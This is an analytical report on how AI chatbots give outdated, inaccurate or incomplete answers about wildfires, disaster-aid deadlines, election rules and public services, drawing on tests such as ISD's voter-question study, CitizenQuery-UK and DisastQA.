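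The chatbot seems to have confused the date the fire started with the date of the update. Each Cal Fire update gives its own date and time at the top and the fire's start date a few lines below. The Ranch Fire's start date was 10 June in every update, so an assistant that presents it as the issue date will make every figure look as if it came from the first day. Here the mistake made an old figure look even older, which might have made a careful user suspicious. Labelling the old figure with today's date would have hidden its age.

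The chatbot correctly listed the active fires and answered basic questions about the agency, but it was less reliable when the journalists changed their wording. It answered "evacuation kit" with a list of supplies, but "go bag", "wildfire ready kit" and "fire preparedness kit" with only a link, although two of those three phrases appear on the linked site. When asked who issues evacuation orders, it sometimes correctly named law enforcement and sometimes answered that it didn't know.

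Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies government chatbots at the University at Albany, judges them by whether their answers are accurate and stay consistent when people phrase the same question differently. She told The Markup that someone with a fire approaching won't stop to think about the best way to ask. The article doesn't say how many questions the journalists asked the chatbot, so their test shows that these failures occurred but can't be used to calculate an error rate.

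Before the launch, Cal Fire spokesman Issac Sanchez and a team of about four tried out questions they expected from the public, and afterwards they reviewed real queries to improve the replies. Sanchez said, "The big message we want to get across is be patient."

That kind of testing can improve the replies to "go bag", but it is poorly suited to finding outdated answers. A tester who asks about a fire once, soon after an update, may get the right figure and miss an error that appears only after the next update. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told The Markup that agencies should set performance criteria before choosing a vendor, ideally with benchmarks from an independent third party. For a fire chatbot, one criterion could be the maximum number of minutes between the release of a new official figure and a correct reply.

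### Why official pages did not keep the chatbot current

The California governor's office had promised "near-real-time" information, and Citibot, the company that built the chatbot, makes a similar claim for its products. Its *Generative AI for Local Government* states that updating a government's website "seamlessly" keeps the chatbot's knowledge current. According to the document, the chatbot searches the government's pages instead of relying on a fixed list of questions and answers, so it should be as current as the website.

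But a page on a government website can be out of date. Cal Fire publishes each update on a separate page and leaves the earlier ones online. The page from the morning of 11 June still lists the fire as active and 10% contained, with an evacuation order from Milpas Drive to High Road. Officials lifted that order the same day, according to KABC, but the page has no notice that later updates replaced it.

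The updates also look alike. CAL FIRE's *Incident Update Ranch Fire* (2025) for 15 June has the same title, location and start date as the one for 11 June, and differs mainly in its containment figure (85% in the later update) and its description of the situation. Software that ranks pages by their resemblance to "Is the Ranch Fire contained?" has little basis for ranking the newer one higher. It needs a separate rule, such as "use the update with the latest date", which works only if the software reads the right date. The chatbot may have lacked such a rule, misread the dates or used an old index. Any of these would explain the reply, but nobody outside Cal Fire and Citibot knows what happened.

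An answer about an active wildfire can become outdated within hours. CAL FIRE's *Chloe Fire Status Update Reports* (2026) lists six updates in two days, three of them between 6:26 and 9:44 a.m. on 2 July. A chatbot that refreshed its copy once a day, at 7 a.m., would have been two updates behind by 10 a.m.

Shared fire names can also cause errors. On 17 June 2025, a week after the San Bernardino County fire began, another Ranch Fire started in Santa Clara County, hundreds of kilometres away. A third page titled *Incident Update Ranch Fire* (2025) reported that fire at 92 acres and 60% containment on its first evening. From then on, a rule that always chose the latest Ranch Fire update would have returned information about the wrong fire to anyone asking about the first. CalMatters probably asked its question a day too early for this to matter, but the same error can affect any user who doesn't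 name a county.

Limiting a chatbot's sources can also exclude the agency in charge. By the evening of 15 June, Cal Fire had handed the San Bernardino County fire over to the federal Bureau of Land Management, so any later news would have come from an agency outside the chatbot's two websites. In a simpler example found by CalMatters, the chatbot replied that Cal Fire had no job openings, while the state's job site listed two. It found nothing in its own sources and reported that nothing existed. Sanchez's proposed reply about evacuation orders carries the same risk.

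One of those sources, Cal Fire's page of 11 June, did include an evacuation order with street names, so missing text doesn't fully explain why the chatbot couldn't provide evacuation orders. That failure may have been fortunate, since the chatbot mixed up old and new containment figures and would probably have mixed up old and new orders too.

R Street Institute argued that Cal Fire should have pulled evacuation orders directly from county emergency systems into its website and written a fixed, vetted page on what to pack. The argument is strong for facts that change quickly. A database can hold one current row for each fire, identified by a number and not just a name. When containment changes from 50% to 85%, the new figure replaces the old one, so a chatbot that looks up the row can't retrieve the outdated figure and doesn't have to pick the newest of several nearly identical pages. The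 data can still arrive late, and the chatbot can still describe it badly.

### Changes since the test

No one seems to have published a repeat of CalMatters' test, so it is unclear whether the chatbot now gives current containment figures. According to The Markup, procurement records show that Cal Fire plans to host the chatbot until at least 2027. An undated Cal Fire post, reproduced on the website Gondola, offers the chatbot for questions about active incidents but directs people to the county sheriff, the local emergency management office and other official agencies for evacuation orders. If the post is more recent than the test, Cal Fire has chosen, at least for now, to refer people elsewhere for orders instead of having the chatbot answer as Sanchez had suggested.

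California has meanwhile started two other projects. Governor of California's *Government, made easier* (2026) announced a pilot of AskCA, an AI assistant for state and local services, including disaster recovery. The state built the assistant's knowledge base with Anthropic's Claude and tested an early version with more than 140 fire recovery leaders and survivors of the wildfire in Altadena, near Los Angeles. The announcement promises "verified sources" but gives no figure for how quickly a change on an agency's page reaches the assistant. A verified source can still be four days old, as the Ranch Fire figure probably was.

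The other project, AwareCA, is a statewide platform that gives the public direct access to information from fire departments and other public safety agencies, Newton reported in October in *Santa Monica Fire Department Joins Regional Fire Agencies in Launching AwareCA* (2026). Direct access removes one source of outdated information, as long as each agency keeps its own entries up to date.

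## Official deadlines and rules

People expect a fire's containment figure to change daily, but an official deadline can stand for years until a legislature passes a new law, a court strikes down a rule or an agency grants an extension.

Assistants can miss such a change because the old rule has had years to spread. County offices, newspapers and voter groups copy it onto their own pages, and developers train models on those pages. When the rule changes, the office in charge corrects its main page, but many copies stay unchanged. An assistant that searches the web may then find one page with the new rule and a dozen with the old one. Choosing the most recent page doesn't always help, because a local voter guide that repeats an old rule in October 2026 has a later date than the 2024 law that replaced the rule.

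When an assistant gives an outdated deadline, the harm depends on how the deadline changed. If officials extended it, the user may give up on something that is still available. If they moved it earlier, the user may miss the real deadline.

### The deadline for Texas flood aid

Floods struck Central Texas in July 2025. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which gives grants to disaster survivors in the United States, at first gave people in ten counties until 4 September to apply, according to its 7 August press release, *One Month Left to Apply for Federal Assistance for Central Texas Flooding* (2025). On 2 September, Governor Greg Abbott announced an extension to 28 September, according to the Texas Division of Emergency Management's *Governor Abbott Announces Extension for FEMA Individual Assistance Registration Period* (2025). FEMA announced the new deadline the next day in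 *Central Texas Flooding Survivors Have Until Sept. 28 to Apply* (2025).

FEMA did not update the August release, and a copy printed on 12 September still gives the 4 September deadline without mentioning the extension. This is normal for a press release, which records what an agency announced on a given day, but it can easily mislead an assistant. If a resident of Kerr County had asked on 10 September, "Can I still apply to FEMA for flood damage?", an assistant that retrieved only the August release would have replied that the deadline passed six days ago. The resident might then not have applied in the 18 days that remained, even though the answer came from the right agency and concerned the right flood.

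The office that administers a deadline isn't always the first to announce a change. In Texas, the governor announced one a day before FEMA issued its press release.

A search for the Texas flood deadline that September could have turned up at least four official dates. One, from FEMA's *South Texas Disaster Assistance Deadline Has Passed but Help Still Available* (2025), was for floods in a different part of the state. Another, reported in San Angelo LIVE!'s *Disaster Unemployment Deadline Extended for Flood-Affected Texans*, was for Disaster Unemployment Assistance, a separate benefit for people who lost work.

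| Date in 2025 | What the deadline applied to |
|---|---|
| 22 July | FEMA aid for the South Texas floods of 26–28 March |
| 4 September | FEMA aid for the July floods, before the extension |
| 28 September | FEMA aid for the July floods, after the extension |
| 29 September | Disaster Unemployment Assistance for the July floods |

For a homeowner with damage from the July floods, 4 September is an outdated answer. The July date and 29 September are wrong because they come from real notices about something else. The 29 September date is more dangerous than the July date because a homeowner who trusted it could apply one day late.

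An answer that gives the correct deadline can still mislead if it omits what applicants can do afterwards. FEMA's *Deadline Approaches for Disaster Assistance but Federal Help Still Available* (2025) set the cutoff at 11:59 p.m. on Sunday 28 September and told survivors that they could still upload documents after that. On 29 September, an assistant that said only "the deadline has passed" would have been correct, but it might have stopped an applicant from sending in a missing form.

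Officials in Alaska also moved their deadlines, twice, after the remnants of Typhoon Halong hit the west of the state in October 2025. In November the State of Alaska (2025) was telling survivors to apply by 9 December for state aid and by 22 December for FEMA aid. *State and FEMA Individual Assistance for Storm Survivors extended to Feb. 20* (2025), a press release from the Alaska Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Management, gives 20 February 2026 as the new deadline for both. The release is dated 13 December, four days after the original state deadline, so a survivor who had given up on state aid on 10 December could apply after all.

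KYUK's *Deadline to apply for October 2025 storm relief extended to April 3* (2026) reports that FEMA announced the second extension on 20 February, the day the previous one was due to end. An assistant that told someone that morning "today is the last day" could have been right at the time but wrong by the evening. By then FEMA had approved $36 million for 2,084 households, an average of about $17,000 each, which gives some idea of how much money a household can lose by missing a deadline.

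In August 2026, FEMA gave Louisiana residents with damage from Tropical Storm Arthur another 30 days to apply for assistance, at the state's request, according to the Louisiana Department of Environmental Quality's *FEMA Extends Deadline to Apply for Assistance to Oct. 1* (2026). An assistant that finds a FEMA deadline has passed therefore has good reason to search for an extension before telling anyone they are too late.

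### The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test

Researchers have tested assistants much more thoroughly on election rules than on disaster aid. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism and online manipulation, questioned six models with web search turned on (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*).

For each of ten US states, the team wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 leading questions based on false or disputed claims. Seven of the ordinary questions were much the same in every state, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?" The other eight were about each state's own procedures or recent changes to them. The team asked every question once in English and once in Spanish, so there were 20 × 10 × 2 × 6 = 2,400 responses. Of these, 900 were answers to ordinary questions in English.

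Before grading, the researchers compiled a full answer to each ordinary question from official websites and from reports on new laws and lawsuits. A language model compared each response with this answer key and flagged possible problems. Seven analysts then assigned the codes by hand.

| Code | What it covers | Share of English answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, specific and clear | A current answer that is complete for the question | 71% |
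| Ambiguous, hedging or incomplete | The core is correct, but a voter who follows it could still fail | 16% |
| Outdated | Dates from a past election, or a recently changed law given as current | 6% |
| Verifiably inaccurate | Contradicts the answer key, treats a conditional outcome as automatic, or invents a requirement, deadline, document or contact | 6% |

The last code combines plainly wrong answers with fabricated details, so the test can't show how common each is. Of the English answers, 29% were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, including 12% that were outdated or inaccurate. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete.

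The six models gave accurate and complete answers 71% of the time on average, but their scores fell into two groups. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. Grok 4.3, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%, with Muse Spark the lowest.

Each score comes from 150 English answers, and the team asked each question only once. Chance alone could plausibly move a score by five to eight points either way, so the order within each group means little. The gap between the groups is too large to be due to chance.

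Some errors came from using the wrong year or date. DeepSeek referred to 2024 election dates 15 times and treated 2025 as the current election cycle in 36 responses, and 20% of its English answers were outdated. Sonnet used 2024 dates nine times. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026 instead of 3 November, which would have sent voters to the polls a day late.

The models did better on the leading questions, refuting the false or misleading claim in 91% of English responses. Part of the reason is that a model can reject a claim without knowing any deadlines. De la Fuente and colleagues also suggest that heavy press coverage of past fraud claims helped. Journalists have written more about whether voting machines switched votes in 2020 than about how long an Arizona voter has to fix a signature.

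The researchers also noticed that models that cost more to query tended to give more complete answers. GPT-5.5 cost about 17.5 cents per response and DeepSeek 1.7 cents. The researchers concluded that voters who don't pay for premium models are more likely to get poor guidance. That may be true, but the team didn't compare free models with paid ones. It tested only the versions consumers get for free, including GPT-5.5.

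Newer models have since replaced the ones in the test and may well score higher, but they still have to find the current rule among the old copies.

### Superseded rules in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Minnesota

Four of the 150 ordinary questions drew especially poor answers. Six models answered each question in two languages, and analysts coded at least seven of the 12 answers as outdated or inaccurate. On three of the four questions, many answers relied on a rule that had been replaced.

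In Arizona, election officials check the signature on a mail ballot. If they can't verify it, the voter has a few days after the election to "cure" the problem by confirming that the signature is genuine. An earlier law allowed five business days for any election that included a federal office. A temporary law, HB 2785, changed this to five calendar days for the 2024–2026 election cycles. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline. For the election on Tuesday 3 November 2026, the two rules work out as follows:

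| Date | Calendar days | Business days |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 4 November | 1 | 1 |
| Thursday 5 November | 2 | 2 |
| Friday 6 November | 3 | 3 |
| Saturday 7 November | 4 | – |
| Sunday 8 November | 5 (current deadline) | – |
| Monday 9 November | – | 4 |
| Tuesday 10 November | – | 5 (old deadline) |

A voter who trusted the old rule and contacted the county on Monday would have been a day late and could have lost their vote. The mistake is hard to notice because both rules allow "five days", so searching for that phrase would seem to confirm the answer. An answer that gave the date, 8 November, would have been much easier to check. Since that was a Sunday, the voter would also have needed to ask how the county accepted corrections at the weekend, which the ISD report doesn't discuss.

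The same error could soon happen in reverse. If HB 2785 lapses after the 2026 elections and legislators don't replace it, the five-business-day rule will return, and a model that has learned the calendar-day rule will be out of date.

Early in 2026, Arizona moved its primary from 4 August to 21 July. In June, Muse Spark still gave the August date, so a voter who relied on it would have missed the primary by two weeks.

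No model got more than 70% of its Arizona answers right, and the best and worst were only 23 percentage points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that current information was hard to find, rather than that the models misread it. In Ohio, by contrast, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that some models handled the same material much better than others. The explanation for Arizona is plausible, but Gemini gave the correct deadline, so the current rule could be found.

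In Pennsylvania, the superseded rule let officials reject a mail ballot if the voter's handwritten date on the outer envelope was missing or incorrect. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that this error alone can't disqualify an otherwise valid ballot. When asked whether voters are told about mistakes on their mail ballots, all six models wrongly answered in at least one language that officials could reject a ballot for the date alone.

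Court rulings may be harder for assistants to track than new statutes. A ruling can change the consequence of breaking a rule without changing the rule's wording, so an assistant can quote the law correctly and still be wrong about what happens to the ballot. A higher court may then reverse the ruling. An answer about a rule in litigation therefore needs an issue time, just as an answer about a power cut does.

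Minnesota voters need a witness for an absentee ballot. Since a change in the law in 2024, any US citizen aged 18 or older can be the witness, but models often gave the older, stricter rule that the witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary.

All three errors count as outdated, but they differ in the harm they can do. A Minnesota voter who finds a registered voter to sign has done more than the law requires, and the ballot is still valid. The error harms a voter who decides not to vote because the only available witness is a sister visiting from Wisconsin. A Pennsylvania voter who dates the envelope because of the old rule loses nothing, but one who has already mailed an undated ballot may wrongly assume that it won't count. In Arizona, a voter can lose their vote by following the assistant's answer.

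The fourth question was about Ohio voters who had missed the deadline for changing their address. The main problem was oversimplification. Models often named the wrong polling place or exaggerated the consequences of casting a provisional ballot (one that officials set aside until they have checked the voter's eligibility) in the wrong location.

### Questions about British government services

ISD warned that its results might not extend to public services that get less attention from journalists and officials. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) cover many such services, including tax, benefits, immigration and childcare, in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. They collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, and had a language model write questions that members of the public might ask, with the expected answers. The result, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 question-and-answer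 pairs.

The team tested 11 models without web search, so the scores mostly reflect what the models had learned in training. Seven models answered 7,355 questions each. The other four, all from OpenAI, answered a sample of 500.

To score a response, a language model splits it into separate claims and counts how many the expected answer supports. Precision is the share of claims that have support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines them:

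score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer about a tax return contains four facts, and the model makes six claims, three of which have support. Precision is 3/6 = 0.5, recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and the score is 0.6.

Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi-K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Medians were higher, between 0.86 and 0.96, because a minority of very poor answers pulled the averages down. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81. Most of its answers matched the official information closely, but some hardly matched it at all, so a user who sees only one answer could get a very poor one.

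The models almost never declined to answer. Abstention rates ranged from 0% to 1.4%, and the software that detected abstentions wrongly flagged about 0.7% of valid answers, so for most models the true rate may be close to zero. Responses were also long, averaging 5 to 17 more claims than the expected answer. When shown three sample answers, six of the 11 models made fewer claims, but five of those six scored lower.

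The scores may be generous, and a score of 0.87 doesn't mean that 87% of the answers were correct. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than gov.uk's text required. If a typical expected answer contains ten facts, Haiku made about 27 claims, and it could score 0.87 only if those ten facts supported about 21 of them, which is hardly possible. The judge, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, may have accepted claims that were merely consistent with the expected answer. However, Majithia and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found only minor differences between the model's verdicts and human ones.

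The benchmark is of limited use for deadlines because the team doesn't report separate scores for deadlines, tax or benefits. The answer key can also go out of date. If the government changes a filing date, a model that gives the new date will lose points until someone updates the key. The team expected this problem and is developing software to refresh the questions periodically.

### Higher error rates in tests of news and election answers

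Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a much larger test of four chatbots. The company, which evaluates AI models, collected 12,542 responses to 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, healthcare and other news topics. About 30% of the responses contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports an overall figure of nearly 36% for election questions. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports nearly 52% for Grok. Forum AI found that 90% of election answers were flawed, but this includes answers with a partisan lean or a citation to foreign state media as well as those with factual errors.

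Only a few of these errors may have involved a deadline or a voting rule. Forum AI's voting-relevant topics include public opinion, Iran, the economy and AI, as well as election procedures. Some of the errors it describes are small, such as a stock price off by a few dollars.

A British test found a similar rate. For *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026), the think tank Demos tested five services (ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika) on a single day before the Scottish Parliament election in May. Factual errors appeared in 34.1% of responses, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. Some errors concerned basic rules, including whether voters needed to bring ID. Lepper (2026), in *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*, reports that ChatGPT got the election date wrong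 by more than two months and that over half of Replika's answers contained errors.

The Scottish test's ranking of the chatbots is hard to reconcile with the American results. The post *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* reports error rates of 46.2% for ChatGPT and 8.97% for Grok in the Scottish test. Forum AI found almost the opposite, with ChatGPT the most accurate and Grok the least, and GPT-5.5 also did best in ISD's test. Users can't safely rely on any one of these rankings to choose an assistant for election questions.

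### Why the error rates differ

Two other tests from 2026 found far fewer errors. States United found almost none in answers to common voter questions, although many answers were incomplete. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions based on the same day's BBC News reports. The top four answered more than 90% correctly when the questions were multiple-choice.

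| Test | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | Common voter questions | A factual error | Near zero |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Same-day news, multiple choice | A wrong choice | Under 10% for the top four |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Voter questions in ten states, in English | An outdated or inaccurate answer | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | The same | The above, or an incomplete answer | 29% |
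| Demos | The Scottish election | A factual error | 34% |
| Forum AI | Elections, including news about them | At least one factual error | 36% |

Model age explains some differences over time. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) found that five models' answers were often inaccurate, based on expert ratings of 130 answers, but those models are long out of date. Age can't explain much of the variation in the table, because all of its tests took place in 2026.

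Grading explains more of the difference in error rates. ISD's rate rises from 12% to 29% when incomplete answers count as errors. Length also matters if a single error makes the whole answer a failure. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims has a 10% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance. Two assistants that are equally accurate on each claim could therefore get very different scores just because one writes longer answers.

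A multiple-choice test is easier for the assistant because the correct answer is on the list. The judge's mistakes also matter. Forum AI used AI judges that agreed with its experts 86% of the time, and the 14% disagreement is larger than ChatGPT's 9% error rate. For ISD, analysts independently regraded 300 responses, but the published report doesn't include how often they agreed with the original codes.

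Whether a model searches for sources also affects the results. In ISD's test, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, probably because the model had not searched. The version of the product may matter too. OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's chatbot trial, saying that models reached through developer access behave differently from the consumer apps. The same objection applies to ISD's test, which used developer access for five of its six models. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that consumer apps may have election safeguards that their test missed.

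The choice of questions probably matters most. Suzgun and colleagues' chatbots did well on events that were only hours old, so new information isn't necessarily difficult for an assistant with web search. But far more old pages contradict a changed rule than contradict the latest reports of a new event. ISD deliberately chose states with recent changes, pending legislation, lawsuits or past controversies, and its researchers warn that the results don't estimate typical performance nationwide.

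The choice of states can change a study's result by a factor of four. With the same models and graders, 7% of answers were outdated or inaccurate in Georgia, compared with 28% in Ohio.

Across both languages, about 270 of the 1,800 ordinary answers in ISD's study, or 15%, were outdated or inaccurate. The four worst questions account for only about 30 of those, and without them the rate would still be about 14%. But a voter who asked one of those four questions was more likely than not to get an outdated or inaccurate answer.

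## Correct answers that leave out what the user needs

In ISD's test of voter questions, 16% of the English answers were incomplete, more than were outdated and inaccurate combined. Incomplete answers are also harder to catch than errors such as a wrong date, because a voter who looks up every sentence will find that they are all true.

### What counts as an omission

A missing detail counts as an omission only if a user who follows an otherwise correct answer could fail without it. A short answer such as "Yes, the order covers your street, so leave now by Route 9" may be all a resident needs. A 400-word answer about packing and pets has an omission if it doesn't mention that Route 9 is the only road still open.

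Vagueness is a different fault from omission. A voter told "You have a few days after the election to fix your signature" at least learns that there is a deadline to look up, while an answer that explains how to fix a signature without mentioning a deadline gives the voter no reason to look for one. ISD grouped vague, hedging and incomplete answers under one code, so its 16% figure doesn't measure omission alone.

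Some cases are harder to decide:

- **The exception affects few people.** Leaving out the torn-off service masts on Mill Lane is still an omission, because the assistant doesn't know whether the resident's house is one of the few affected.
- **The answer links to a page with the missing detail.** ISD gave full marks to answers that raised an exception and sent the voter to an official source for the specifics. A bare link is weaker, because the user doesn't know there is an exception to look for.
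- **The issuing body had not yet published the detail.** No assistant could have included it, so this isn't an omission.

In *Beyond Omission*, Roy (2026) calls a detail critical if leaving it out of an otherwise adequate answer would create a real safety risk, defeat the task, make a key decision impossible or distort the conclusion. Roy gave three models 157 everyday tasks, such as fixing a device or dealing with a computer virus, and checked the answers for 348 critical details.

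Outright omissions were rare. In English, GPT-6.1 Sol left out none of the critical details, and two small open models left out one and five. But one of the small models, Qwen3.5-9B, fell short on 35 details, including 19 that it covered inadequately. Roy's examples of inadequate content include a safeguard given without its condition, which would be an omission under the definition above. Answers with a near-zero omission rate in one study may therefore count as incomplete in another.

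### The States United test

States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries twice. In September and October 2025, its researchers asked about six states, including how to register to vote and when the primary and general elections were. They collected 497 responses and found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, they collected another 402 responses and found no errors.

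The improvement is probably real, but the two rounds aren't directly comparable. The second covered three states instead of six and asked a wider range of questions. At least 79 of its responses were only lists of links, because Google had stopped writing summaries for many election queries. Such lists are unlikely to contain factual errors.

The written answers in the second round often lacked useful information:

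| Measure | ChatGPT | Google's written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the state election site, all questions | 39.4% | 55.6% |
| Mentioned it when asked for the closest polling place | 88.2% | 100% |
| Mentioned it in answer to other questions | 33.6% | 50% |
| Incomplete list of candidates for governor | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Incomplete list for attorney general | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| Incomplete list for secretary of state | 28.6% | 42.9% |

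"When is the general election?" can be answered completely without a link, though "How do I register?" may need one. The low referral rates therefore don't mean that most answers left out something the voter needed.

Much of the trouble with candidate lists came from Arizona, where at least nine people had declared for governor and more could still file. Every written answer about that race left out at least one candidate, compared with 77.8% of answers in Michigan and 44.4% in Pennsylvania. ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for these questions, linking to it an average of 5.61 times in each answer about a governor's race.

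States United counted the lists as accurate because the people named were real candidates. That is fair if the answer begins "The candidates include", but an incomplete list that begins "The candidates are" is false. The harm is limited either way, because the ballot will show every name. But a voter who researches only the people on the assistant's list could overlook the candidate they would have preferred.

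### Why polling-place questions got more referrals

An assistant can't give a specific answer to "Where is my closest polling location in Michigan?" without the user's address. States United argues that AI platforms also can't match an address to precinct maps in real time, so the only responsible reply is to send the voter to the state's lookup tool. An assistant connected to that tool could in principle match an address the user gave, but the assistants tested evidently didn't.

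When a user asks "How do I register to vote in Michigan?", an assistant can describe the steps and stop without referring the user to the official site, because a general explanation sounds complete. Whether it gives a referral probably depends less on how much the user needs the site than on whether the assistant can write a plausible answer without it.

The polling-place rates are based on few answers. ChatGPT's figures are consistent with 15 mentions in about 17 responses, so the exact percentage means little, but the gap between 88.2% and 33.6% is too wide to be due to chance, even in so small a sample.

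### Details that appear only when users ask

Utah requires voters to write four identification digits on a mail ballot. In 2026, officials can still count a ballot without the digits if they verify the voter's signature. When ISD's researchers asked AI models about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check.

De la Fuente and colleagues also examined 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail in Utah. Only nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the fallback.

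The five answers that gave the digit requirement without the signature-check fallback were more likely to mislead voters than the 27 that mentioned neither. A voter who had already posted a ballot without the digits could have concluded from one of the five that it wouldn't count. Someone who relied on one of the 27 might have left the digits out, but their vote could still have been valid after a signature check.

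A common difficulty with exceptions is that the users who most need to hear about a fallback usually don't know it exists, so they can't ask about it.

### Incomplete answers in Spanish

In ISD's test, the share of complete and accurate answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. About ten of those 16 points came from incomplete, ambiguous or hedging answers, and the rest came from outdated and inaccurate ones.

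Only 42% of the Spanish answers to "Can I vote by mail?" were complete, a share 35 percentage points lower than in English. Muse Spark gave a complete Spanish answer for one of the ten states, Arizona. Across all questions, Spanish answers sometimes left out deadlines, the option of a provisional ballot or some of the accepted forms of identification.

The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer, so length doesn't explain the difference. Some translated terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices. Failing to search may also have contributed, since fewer than one in ten Spanish answers without citations were complete.

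De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had the knowledge but left it out, so the gap won't necessarily close as models improve. The English answers support the claim that the models had the knowledge. The claim about the gap is less certain, because its size already varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 lost only 7 points in Spanish, while Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini each lost more than 20.

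Roy found a similar split in Bengali. GPT-6.1 Sol covered critical details almost equally well in Bengali and English, while the two small open models fully completed 13 to 15 percentage points fewer tasks in Bengali. Most of their additional failures in Bengali involved content that was wrong, insufficient or only partly present. Roy's tasks did not involve searching for local rules, so the results can't show whether a stronger model would close the gap in ISD's test.

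### Scoring completeness by key points

A grader who only looks for false statements will miss omissions, so researchers need a list of what a complete answer contains. *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides such lists for 200 open-ended questions, 25 for each of eight types of disaster. Experts wrote each reference answer from a disaster report or similar document, then divided it into separate facts called key points, with an average of 4.4 per answer. Human graders checked which key points each model's response contained, regardless of wording. The share it contained is called coverage, and is much like recall in the CitizenQuery benchmark.

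Suppose the reference answer for Mill Lane contains four points: the estimate is noon on Thursday, it may change, houses with torn-off masts need an electrician, and the utility issued the notice at 3:20 p.m. A response that leaves out only the point about masts has 75% coverage.

The team tested 20 models in three ways: with no documents, with the right passage mixed in with four plausible but unhelpful ones, and with the right passage alone. Four of the models show the range of effects:

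| Model | No documents | Right passage and four others | Right passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.1% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 84.7% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 79.1% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 72.9% | 69.7% | 89.7% |

When given only the right passage, the small Qwen model nearly matched GPT-5.2. Finding the right document mattered more than the choice between those two models. But irrelevant passages can cause a model to leave out useful facts. Gemma-7B did worse with a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages than with no passages at all.

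Even when given only the right page, GPT-5.2 missed about 5% of the key points, or roughly one point for every four answers. How much that matters depends on which points it missed, but coverage gives every point the same weight, so leaving out the torn-off masts lowers the score no more than leaving out the issue time. Some of GPT-5.2's omissions were figures such as casualty counts, which a resident usually doesn't need in order to act. Coverage also doesn't account for false statements that a response adds.

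These questions are easier than the one from Mill Lane because their answers come from fixed documents. A model can learn many of the facts in training, which is why coverage was already high even when the model was given no documents.

### Advice for the next few minutes

Omissions may be more common when a user needs to act at once. In *RESPONSE*, Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) asked people to look at pictures of disasters and write what someone should do immediately, after a week and after a month. Fifty evaluators then compared this advice with GPT-4 Turbo's. One criterion was sufficiency, meaning whether the answer and its explanation gave complete information that suited the situation.

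For immediate action, the evaluators rated GPT-4 Turbo's answer more sufficient than the human answer in 31.4% of comparisons and less sufficient in 59%. The rest were ties. They rated the model's answer more sufficient in 56% of comparisons for the following week and 62% for the following month.

One question was how to protect a home near a river from flooding. The human answer was to slow the water with sandbags. GPT-4 Turbo's answer was "avoid contact, report to authorities immediately", which is reasonable general advice but doesn't protect the home.

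This is weak evidence about today's assistants. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and the test limited each answer to 15 words, so the model had to leave almost everything out. The human writers had the same limit, but they were members of the public, and environmental engineers checked only a sample of their work. The results also measure which answers people preferred, and those may not be the ones that would have kept them safe. In another example, the evaluators preferred "announce the news of the flooding" to the model's advice to seek higher ground.

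### General advice in place of local facts

An assistant that lacks a local fact often writes something general instead. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measured this with 69 cases from October 2026 in which the US National Weather Service had an alert in effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave preparedness advice for each place, once with the alerts and once without.

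Without the alerts, 26 of the 69 answers implied that conditions were calm or that there was no immediate threat. Another 19 discussed a different hazard, 7 played down the danger, and 17 dealt with the hazard properly. When the model received the alerts with the same prompt, no answer gave false reassurance and 65 dealt with the hazard properly.

The answers left out the alert, and many also made false statements, such as "There is no immediate threat" during a warning. An answer about heat during a flood warning may be entirely true but still leave out the flood, the one hazard the resident needs to act on.

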